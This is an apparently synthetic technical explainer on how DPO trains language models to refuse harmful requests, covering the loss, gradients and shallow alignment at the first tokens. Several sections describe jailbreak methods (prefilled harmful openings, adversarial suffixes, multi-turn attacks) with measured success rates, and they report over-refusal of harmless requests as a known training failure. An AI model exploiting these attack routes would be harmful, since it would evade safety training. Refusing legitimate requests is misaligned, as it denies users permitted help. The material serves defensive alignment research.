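# Token weighting in direct preference optimisation for refusal training

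## How DPO trains a model to refuse

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same request, where someone has judged one response better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The paper's experiments covered film reviews, summaries of forum posts and general dialogue, and the dialogue test compared responses only on helpfulness.

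Developers have since applied DPO to safety, using pairs in which the better response is a refusal and the worse one is a harmful answer. They still use this method. For example, *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Bilibili trained a small chat model with DPO on more than 100,000 pairs, targeting safety, writing and instruction following.

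### From token probabilities to a response's log-probability

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the request and the response so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The system samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the response and repeats the process. If "I" has probability 0.40 as the first token and "cannot" has probability 0.75 after "I", the probability that the response starts with "I cannot" is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30.

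The probability of a whole response is a longer product of the same kind, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. Because the log-probability is summed over tokens, not averaged, it is nearly always far lower for a long response than for a short one.

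Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual stage before DPO, raises this sum for a set of example responses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the SFT loss as the negative of this sum, averaged over the examples. SFT includes no responses to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes SFT as a per-token update and preference training as a response-level update. That description fits the human judgement, which is about the whole response, but the response-level quantity in DPO is still just the sum above.

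### The loss

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over outputs drawn from the first distribution, and is zero only when the distributions are identical.

RLHF uses it as a brake. The developer maximises the score $r(x,y)$ of the model's responses minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. This problem has an exact solution: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved that expression for the score:

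$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, because it runs over all possible responses, but it depends on the request alone. They then used the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same request, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference, and the separate scoring model goes with it. Only probabilities that two language models can supply remain. Let $\ell(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response, the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. For one pair, with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

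$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)] \big)$$

and training minimises its average over the data set.

The log-ratio for the chosen response measures how much more probable the refusal has become since training began, and the log-ratio for the rejected response measures the same for the harmful answer. The margin is the first log-ratio minus the second. Both are relative to the reference model, so the loss depends on how far the probabilities have moved from that model's. A refusal that the model already gave nine times in ten and one that it almost never gave both start with a log-ratio of zero. The outer functions turn the margin into a penalty, which is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the margin is zero and approaches zero as the margin grows.

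A small $\beta$ lets the model move a long way from the reference before the loss levels off, because $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. To bring the loss for a pair down to 0.1, the margin must reach about 22.5 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only about 4.5 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5 in its experiments on refusal.

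Some constraint on lowering probabilities does seem necessary. Rafailov and colleagues also tried simply raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's, with no reference model. When trained this way on summarisation, the model wrote the word "when" over and over, which they attributed to the lack of a constraint on lowering probabilities.

### One loss, worked through

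In this example, a harmful request has the chosen response "I cannot help" and the rejected response "Sure here is". Each word counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Response | Token | Reference model | Model in training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | I | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.693 |
| Chosen | cannot | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.405 |
| Chosen | help | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rejected | Sure | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
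| Rejected | here | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.223 |
| Rejected | is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The probability of the chosen response has risen from 0.03 to 0.09, a log-ratio of 1.099. The probability of the rejected response has fallen from 0.18 to 0.072, a log-ratio of −0.916. The margin is 1.099 + 0.916 = 2.015. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\sigma(0.2015) = 0.550$ and the loss is −log 0.550 = 0.597, down from 0.693 at the start. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss would be 0.311.

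Now suppose that another training run leaves "I" at 0.20 and "cannot" at 0.50, and raises "help" from 0.30 to 0.90. The chosen response again has probability 0.09, so the margin and the loss are the same as before. But the model from the run that raised the opening begins 30 per cent of its responses with "I cannot", compared with 10 per cent for the model from the run that raised "help". In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published, the loss function receives only one number per response from the model being trained and one from the reference model, so it can't use the probabilities of individual tokens.

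Real refusals leave much more room to lower the loss through small changes to many tokens. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model from Meta. If the probability of every token in such a refusal rose by about seven per cent, the log-ratio would be roughly 22, enough for a loss near 0.1 at the usual $\beta$. The value of the loss doesn't rule this out, but whether training takes that route depends on the gradient.

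### Where the pairs come from

A refusal data set can be small. Zhao and colleagues built one from 400 harmful requests in two public test sets, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. A safety-trained model wrote the refusals, and a copy of that model that they had deliberately made compliant wrote the harmful answers. People checked each pair.

The wording of the refusals used in training affects both the refusal rate and the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues compared refusals written by people with refusals that their own SFT model produced under a special system prompt. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model gave their tokens low probability, and training towards them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities. Li and colleagues kept the model's own refusals, which they say avoided both problems.

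Preference pairs can also train a model not to refuse harmless requests. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes preference data that ranks a safe answer above an unsafe one when the request is harmful, and a proper answer above a needless refusal when the request is harmless. This data was used to train reward models, which score responses in RLHF, but DPO uses the same format.

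### Attacks and measures

A jailbreak is a manipulation that gets a harmful answer out of a model that would refuse the plain request. Zhao and colleagues test against several kinds:

- With a prefilled response, the attacker supplies the first tokens of the answer and the model continues from them. Anybody who runs an open model controls its output in this way, and Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude as a steering feature.
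- An adversarial suffix is a string at the end of the request that makes compliance more likely. GCG and AutoDAN are two automated methods of this kind.
- A multi-turn attack, such as Crescendo, spreads the request over a conversation that begins harmlessly.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests under attack, and call the share of harmful answers without an attack the harmfulness rate. The rate depends on the judge, which is normally another language model. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini throughout, but gave it different instructions for different attacks. For prefilled responses, an answer counted as harmful if it broke a safety policy. For multi-turn conversations, answers that indirectly helped the attacker's aim also counted. For suffix attacks, only unambiguous instances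 of the harmful behaviour counted. Rates for two training methods are therefore comparable under the same attack, but a multi-turn rate is much less comparable with a suffix rate.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Zhao and colleagues measure it as the share of 350 safe requests from XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution, that the model refuses. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which applies DPO to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, uses a simpler detector that looks for typical refusal phrases in the first 400 characters. According to the paper, the detector measures refusal behaviour, not the safety of the content. An answer that apologises at length and then complies would presumably count as a refusal.

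Over-refusal is easy to overlook when models are judged by attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero. *Suan* (2026), which proposes a replacement for DPO, reports that standard methods of this family often lead to over-refusal. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a more specific case in a related problem, defending AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the files they read. Training with DPO on 30,000 examples made the model more likely to refuse when it met text resembling an attack, even if the text was harmless and shared only surface features with one.

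A test is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in the requests, the kind of attack or both. The suffix attacks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments differ in both, and their requests are 400 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a benchmark absent from the training set. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO behaves under such shifts. They trained a model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for a model trained by reinforcement learning. This result is encouraging, but the articles were not designed to make the model fail.

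### The question of equal weight

The log-ratio of "cannot" counts as much in DPO's margin as that of a full stop two hundred tokens later. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) raises this as a general objection to DPO and related algorithms, because the first tokens of a response are the most uncertain and the many later tokens dilute them. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) multiplies each token's log-ratio by a separate weight. Equal weighting is at least a defensible default for most preferences, such as a preference for a clearer summary over a muddled one, because quality is spread over the whole text. It is harder to defend for refusal, because if a few tokens decide whether the model refuses, a loss that weights all tokens equally may not train those few enough.

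## Which tokens decide a refusal

A deciding token is one at which a response turns towards refusal or compliance. Let $R_t$ be the probability that the response ends up as a refusal, given the request and the first $t$ tokens of the response. $R_t$ jumps up or down at a deciding token and hardly changes at most other tokens. The claim that refusals have only a few deciding tokens comes largely from Qi and colleagues, who compared models with and without safety training at each token position.

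### Where safety training changes a model

They took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then ran these answers through a safety-trained chat model and through its base model, which has had only general pre-training on text. At each position $k$ they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

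$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that position. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment, meaning safety training that has changed the model's behaviour mainly at the first few response tokens. In their extreme example, a model assigns probability zero to the first token of a harmful answer but probability one to the rest of the answer once that token is in place. The whole answer therefore has probability zero, but anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest.

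KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it also picks up changes in style and format. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, trains a model to assess the request before answering. Both the safety-trained model and an unaligned counterpart diverge sharply from the base model at the first token, because the base model starts answering immediately. The divergence between the safety-trained and unaligned models is spread over the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. A peak at the first token is therefore not necessarily related to safety, and training can move the safety-relevant peak elsewhere.

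Qi and colleagues measured released chat models. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison for models they had trained with DPO, and also found the change concentrated on the first few tokens. They saw the same pattern with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a loss that only lowers the probability of harmful responses. Their SFT-based models changed more evenly across positions, but the training for these models included refusals after harmful openings, which may account for part of the difference.

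Training methods differ in how shallow their effects are. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far training has lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 for the baseline and 9.0 for the Staged-Competence training schedule. A reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less probable, so even the baseline changed the later positions. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for reasoning models, reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout the response on safety data.

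### Supplying the opening

A more direct test is to write the first few tokens of a model's response and see how the model continues. When Qi and colleagues started responses with a refusal, base models with no safety training became almost harmless. The table gives the share of HEx-PHI requests that received a harmful answer.

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
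| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Models learn in pre-training how to continue a refusal that has already begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the opening words likely. The released chat models are consistent with this. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1 per cent of its responses to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

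An attacker can exploit the same dependence. Without an attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave essentially no harmful answers on HEx-PHI. Prefilling the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate to 42.1 per cent, and prefilling 10, 20 and 40 tokens raised it to 51.5, 56.1 and 57.0 per cent, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also found that attack success rises with the length of the prefilled response, using 100 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Even after 40 harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to give a harmful answer 43 per cent of the time, so some resistance to the attack remains at that depth.

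An attacker may not need to supply the opening. Varying the random sampling settings alone produced a 54.9 per cent success rate against the same model. Qi and colleagues attribute this to some samples missing the usual refusal opening and then continuing without it.

### A single trigger token

In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how short the opening of a refusal can be. They sent each model 36 harmful requests, collected two refusals per request and counted how often each token came first. "I" opened 87.5 per cent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals and 86.1 per cent of those from Vicuna-7B, another open chat model. It opened every refusal from several other models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.0.

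This count does not show whether compliant answers also begin with "I". For requests about hazardous knowledge, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that almost none do. Llama-3.1-8B mostly starts its compliant answers with words like "The" and "To". *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that all 300 refusals from the model Qwen2.5-Omni open with "I'm", while none of its 180 compliant answers begins with "I".

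Gu and colleagues based a defence on the pattern. Their method, D-STT, draws the first token of every response, even to harmless requests, from the recorded refusal openings, then lets the model write the rest as usual. On Vicuna-7B it cut the success rate of GCG from 98 per cent to 0 and that of PAIR, another automated attack, from 88 to 6. It did less well against ReNeLLM, an attack that disguises requests as other tasks, where the rate fell from 100 to 46 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the average success rate over eight attacks fell from 50.75 to 15 per cent.

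These rates come from searching the responses for set refusal phrases, which is a crude method. The researchers also read 50 responses per model that the search had classed as harmless and found no harmful continuations.

Gu and colleagues ran a control in which every response began with "Hi" instead of "I". Under PAIR, this reduced Vicuna's rate from 88 to 46 per cent, about half the reduction that D-STT achieved. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, "Hi" left the rate at 18 per cent, while D-STT brought it to zero. So "I" has an effect of its own, but on Vicuna a good part of the benefit presumably comes from displacing the first token that the attack was steering the model towards.

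A response that begins with "I" can also still go on to either refuse or comply. With D-STT running, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered a question about wrapping presents with "I'm glad you asked!" and a list of tips. In one of the failures, Vicuna answered a harmful request dressed up as code editing with "I have enhanced the code" and complied. Forcing more of the refusal opening narrows what can follow, but it also lowers answer quality. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the answer-quality score fell by about 1.5 per cent with one forced token, 11 per cent with two and 23.5 per cent with four. Much of the commitment to refuse evidently comes after "I", with words such as "cannot" and "apologize".

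### The first token in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the first token of a response is the start of its reasoning. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 begin most responses to harmful requests with "Okay" or "Alright", including many that end in refusal. The first word would therefore be a poor guide to whether these models refuse.

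Yang and colleagues extracted directions associated with refusal from the internal activations of ordinary chat models in the same families. They then measured how strongly the activations of both the chat and reasoning models pointed in those directions at every token. While reading a harmful request, the reasoning models partly matched the chat models, but their refusal signal dropped sharply at the first generated token and the chat models' signal did not. Over 100 harmful requests, the gap between the paired models widened by 189 per cent on the paper's normalised measure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, but by only 20 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

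They then forced the first token to be "Safety". On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 49.20 to 20.13 per cent for the Qwen-based model (R1-7B) and from 37.38 to 4.47 per cent for the Llama-based one (R1-8B). Longer phrases did not consistently lower the rate further. With the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first.", the rates were 24.60 and 10.54 per cent, both higher than with the single word.

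The drop in the refusal signal is weaker evidence than these interventions, because it also appears on some harmless requests. This happens in R1-8B, while the signal in R1-7B stays fairly stable. A drop at the first token therefore doesn't by itself show that an answer is unsafe.

Yang and colleagues built a defence on this finding, SafeToken, which places one trained artificial token at the start of the response. It works well on plain harmful requests, reducing R1-8B's rate on StrongReject to 2.2 per cent. GCG still succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time, down from 62.0, and attacks from the WildJailbreak collection 23.2 per cent, down from 50.8. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SafeToken has limited robustness under strong jailbreaks. They attribute this to such attacks often acting earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. If so, a defence at the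 first token acts too late, because the model no longer recognises the request as harmful.

### The turn back to refusal

A token that decides a refusal can also come later in a response. If an attacker has supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, or the model has produced them by chance, the model can refuse only by breaking off. Zhao and colleagues point to words such as "However" and "cannot" where the model breaks off.

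Gu and colleagues tested an attack designed to make Llama-2-7B-Chat continue in a friendly way after a forced "I". In one response, the model wrote "I'm happy to help!", then "However, I must inform you", and refused. Measuring only the first few tokens would have classed this response as compliance.

The first refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of a response, according to earlier work on a method called DeRTa that Xie and colleagues cite. But an attacker can fill those 20 tokens with harmful text. Resistance to such prefilled responses depends on the probability of "However" or "cannot" after the harmful text, which can be very low even in a model that almost always opens with "I cannot" without a prefill.

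### Why a list of words is not enough

Because "cannot" often decides a refusal, one approach would be to list such words and give them more weight in training. The probabilities below are invented for the example refusal "I cannot help with that, and I cannot point you elsewhere."

| Response so far | Probability that it ends as a refusal |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 |
| I | 0.80 |
| I cannot | 0.99 |
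| I cannot help with that, and I | 0.99 |
| I cannot help with that, and I cannot | 0.99 |

The first "cannot" raises the probability of refusal from 0.80 to 0.99. The second continues a refusal that is already settled, but a word list would give both the same weight. After a harmful opening, the probability of refusal may have fallen to 0.05. If the model then writes "But I cannot continue", that "cannot" matters more than either of the others.

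An automatically compiled list of tokens has the same problem. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, ran refusals through a safety-trained Qwen model and its base model, and averaged the difference in each token's probability over all positions. The ten tokens with the largest differences include "I" and "cannot", but also "can", "or", "but" and the comma. Because the differences are averaged over positions, the list can't distinguish a comma that decides a refusal, if any does, from other commas.

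Researchers can at least separate a word's effect from the effect of its usual position. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes the average KL divergence at a given word and subtracts the average for the positions where that word occurs. This still gives only one value per word, so estimating $R_t$ itself makes more sense for finding the deciding point in a particular response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) estimates it after each sentence by cutting the chain of thought there, having the model complete it ten times, and scoring the results. The same procedure would work for single tokens but would take much more compute.

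Some refusals contain no word that a list of refusal words could match. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, includes implicit refusals with no refusal phrase, as well as responses that offer other information instead of what the user requested.

### Decisive does not mean under-trained

These experiments establish that the outcome depends heavily on a few tokens, but not that training has given those tokens too little weight. The opening of a refusal is a good counterexample. Replacing it changes what Llama-2-7B-Chat does, but the model already produces a refusal opening for 96 per cent of harmful requests, and safety training changed the model most at the opening. The outcome depends on the opening because language models condition every token on those before it, which they do even when they have learned the earlier tokens well.

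Wang and colleagues also changed the probabilities of 50 tokens from their list in Qwen2.5-7B. Making the tokens more likely at every step cut the attack success rate from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, while doing the same for random tokens gave a rate of 35.0 per cent. Blocking the listed tokens raised the rate only to 41.5 per cent. So the tokens are close to sufficient for avoiding a harmful answer, but the model can mostly avoid one without them. These results need the same caution, since they don't measure how much training the tokens had received.

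*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) goes further and calls tokens "undertrained" if the base model still gives them a higher probability than the aligned model does. This criterion is too weak. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever training raises the probability of some tokens, it must lower that of others. Even perfect safety training would leave many tokens that meet the criterion. The paper finds more of these tokens in harmful contexts, which is evidence of where the two models differ but does not show that training stopped too soon.

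Returning to a refusal after a harmful opening is a better candidate for under-training, since the KL divergence is low there and prefilling attacks succeed so often. There are at least two possible explanations. The loss may give too little weight to later tokens; *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives small gradients at late positions for both SFT and DPO. Or the training data may contain no refusals that begin after harmful text, in which case there are no such tokens to upweight. Distinguishing these explanations requires training runs on identical data that differ only in the weight on the deciding tokens.

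## How the DPO gradient is shared among tokens

DPO trains a language model by gradient descent, which moves the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A token's influence on that movement depends on its current probability and on a factor common to the whole preference pair, even though DPO's margin weights all tokens equally.

### From the loss to a single token

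Let $m$ be the margin, so that the loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants and drop out of the gradient. The weights therefore move in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right]$$

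Each token contributes one term to the gradient. The shared factor, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, multiplies every term in both sums. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and approaches zero as the margin grows.

The terms themselves differ in size. If $z_v$ is the logit of vocabulary entry $v$ at some position, the softmax function gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y_t)}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi(y_t) & \text{if } v = y_t \\ -\pi(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

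The gradient term for a chosen token raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. For a rejected token, the signs are reversed. We call 1 minus a token's probability its push. A chosen token with probability 0.05 has a push of 0.95, and one with probability 0.9 has a push of 0.1.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive the same expression in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They write the shared factor as $1-a$ and describe $a$ as a value for one token position, but the sigmoid in their DPO loss takes the whole margin, so $a$ is the same at every position. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method whose effective learning rate varies from token to token.

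As training succeeds, pushes on chosen tokens shrink, while pushes on rejected tokens grow and only the shared factor limits them. In the earlier example, the probability of "cannot" in the refusal rose from 0.50 to 0.75, which halved its push from 0.50 to 0.25. The probability of "Sure" in the harmful answer fell from 0.50 to 0.25, which increased its push from 0.50 to 0.75.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that process images as well as text, argues that this restraint is often too weak for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model was already unlikely to give. One reason is that the shared factor in the formula depends on how far the probabilities have moved since training began, so even a harmful answer that the model was very unlikely to give starts with a factor of 0.5. If its first token has probability 0.001, the push on that token is 0.999.

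SFT divides its gradient among the tokens of a refusal in the same proportions as DPO, because both use the same log-probabilities. But DPO also multiplies every token's gradient by a shared factor, so progress on some tokens reduces the update for the others. Without this factor, a token with probability 0.05 in SFT keeps a gradient of 0.95 on its logit however well the model has learned the rest of the refusal.

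### Where the two responses part

Where the chosen and rejected responses follow the same text, their gradient terms at least partly cancel. If both responses begin with "I", the two terms for "I" are identical, so that token adds nothing to the gradient. At the first position where the responses differ, the model's prediction is still the same for both because the preceding text is the same, so the terms for the rest of the vocabulary cancel. This leaves a push of exactly 1 up on the chosen token's logit and 1 down on the rejected token's.

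Suppose the refusal starts with "I", which has probability 0.20, and the harmful answer starts with "Sure", which has probability 0.50. The refusal's term raises the logit of "I" by 0.80 units. The harmful answer's term lowers the logit of "Sure" and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, which adds 0.20 for "I". The total is 1, and it would still be 1 if "I" had a probability of 0.99, because the probability of "I" cancels out of the sum. After this position, the two responses have different preceding text, so the probabilities no longer cancel.

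Zhao and colleagues treat a whole response as a single token, so their gradient has this form, raising one logit and lowering another by equal amounts. Their formula is correct at the first token where the responses differ, but it can't describe how the remaining tokens share the gradient.

In most refusal pairs, the chosen and rejected responses first differ at or near a token that determines whether the response is a refusal. DPO therefore gives the largest possible push to the kind of token that critics say it neglects. Whether this is enough depends on how many other tokens share the gradient.

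### A refusal of 60 tokens

Suppose that a refusal has one deciding token, with probability 0.05, and 59 other tokens with probability 0.9 each. Counting only the refusal's own terms, the deciding token has a push of 0.95 and the others have a combined push of 5.9. The deciding token therefore supplies about 14 per cent of the total, far more than its one-sixtieth share of the tokens, but the other 59 tokens still supply 86 per cent.

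Now suppose that each of the 59 tokens gains 0.1 nats of log-probability (a nat is one unit on the natural-logarithm scale), which raises its probability from 0.9 to about 0.995. The margin grows by 5.9. With $\beta = 0.5$, the shared factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 and the loss for the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.051, even though the model still gives the deciding token a probability of 0.05. That token now accounts for three quarters of the refusal's total push, but its update is a tenth of its original size.

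The strongest argument that DPO underweights deciding tokens is that if other tokens can satisfy the margin, the updates stop before the deciding token's probability has changed. The argument that the deciding token gets only a small share of each update is weaker, because small updates can still add up over many steps.

Zhao and colleagues found the same saturation at the level of whole responses, where the effective learning rate shrinks roughly as $e^{-\beta C}$ once the chosen response's logit has gained $C$ more than the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $C = 5.9$, this gives 0.052, close to the exact value of 0.050. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, offer weaker support from a simulation. They treat alignment losses as measures of the distance between safe and harmful responses. When they compared four such measures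 on pairs of normal distributions that they moved further and further apart, the one they derived from DPO levelled off first.

The shared factor depends strongly on $\beta$. With the default of 0.1, the same gain of 5.9 nats lowers the factor only to 0.36. Zhao and colleagues trained their DPO models with 0.5, so those models were more exposed to this problem.

Making the harmful answer less probable is an easier way to increase the margin than making the refusal more probable. Since no probability can exceed one, the 59 predictable tokens of the refusal can gain at most 6.2 nats in total. A rejected token's log-probability has no lower limit, and a single token that falls from 0.5 to 0.001 adds 6.2 nats to the margin. Making every token of a 200-token harmful answer three per cent less probable adds 6.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, either change takes the shared factor below 0.05, even if the tokens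 have nothing to do with refusing. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the general problem to losses that specify only the difference between two responses. Such losses also permit likelihood displacement, in which the refusal's own probability falls while the margin grows.

### Which tokens improve first

By assumption, the predictable tokens in the example improve and the deciding token doesn't. The shared factor can't cause this difference, because it slows learning for the whole pair without changing which token's probability changes fastest.

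If training could adjust every token's logit independently, the deciding token would gain log-probability about 90 times as fast as one predictable token, and 1.5 times as fast as all 59 together. This is because the gradient raises its logit 9.5 times as fast as a predictable token's, and each unit of logit adds 9.5 times as much to its log-probability. Leaving the harmful answer aside, by the time the deciding token reaches a probability of 0.5, it has added 2.3 nats to the margin and the others have added 1.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, the shared factor is then 0.12. So in this idealised case, DPO makes refusal ten times as likely before the pair saturates.

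Real models compute all their logits from the same weights, so an update for one token affects others. Ren and Sutherland describe this with a matrix, the empirical neural tangent kernel, that measures how far an update for one prediction moves the logits of another. Suppose an update at any of the 59 positions moves the logits at the other 58 by a tenth as much as it moves its own, and doesn't move the deciding token's logits. The 59 tokens then reinforce one another, and together they initially gain log-probability more than four times as fast as the deciding token.

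The figure of a tenth is invented, but some reinforcement of this kind seems likely. The later parts of refusals resemble each other in tone and vocabulary, so a single change of style can raise the probability of many of their tokens at once. The underweighting argument therefore depends on how strongly the updates for routine refusal tokens reinforce each other compared with those for the deciding token. One could measure this, but the loss formula alone doesn't determine it.

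Zhao and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the recent size of its gradient. If the shared factor falls tenfold for every pair at about the same time, AdamW largely restores the size of the updates. Saturation then matters mainly because a saturated pair has less influence relative to pairs that the model has yet to separate, and to any additional loss on harmless examples, which Zhao and colleagues included to preserve general abilities.

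### The argument that late tokens receive little gradient

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the underweighting argument. It assumes that once a response is under way, the next token is almost certain. Specifically, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives every next token in the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The assumption covers both refusals and harmful answers. Finite responses satisfy it trivially if $t_c$ is placed at the end, so it is meaningful only if $t_c$ comes early.

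The proof runs through the softmax function. When one token has nearly all the probability, changing the logits hardly changes the distribution. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, then the gradient of a late token's log-probability is smaller than

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The bound applies to SFT directly, and to DPO because DPO multiplies the same token gradients by one bounded factor, which is 0.5 for every pair at the first step. The rest of the proof is by induction. A step that barely changes the late predictions leaves them nearly certain, so the next step barely changes them either. According to the theorem, both methods therefore concentrate their updates on the early tokens that start a refusal and leave the later predictions close to the base model's.

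If this is right, the opening of a refusal gets most of the gradient without any special weighting. The result also follows from the simpler formula above, in which a token with probability 0.99 has a push of only 0.01. The simpler formula gives stronger suppression than the theorem, because the push falls in proportion to $\epsilon$ rather than its square root.

However, small gradients on many tokens can add up to a large total. In a 325-token refusal, for example, 324 tokens with probability 0.99 each contribute a push of 0.01, for a total of 3.24. This is more than three times the push of 0.95 from a deciding token with probability 0.05. The theorem's bound on the total grows with the number of late tokens for the same reason. The gradient therefore concentrates on early tokens only if the late tokens' probabilities are close enough to 1 to offset their number.

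The theorem also requires the learning rate to stay below a limit that is inversely proportional to the number of training steps, which caps the total distance the weights can travel. A run of many epochs at an ordinary learning rate may exceed this cap, in which case the theorem makes no prediction about the late tokens.

The assumption of near-certainty is the more serious difficulty. The paper checked it by measuring next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The paper considers values around 0.5 already high for open-ended text, since many wordings can express the same thing. It presents the measurements as evidence for a soft version of the assumption.

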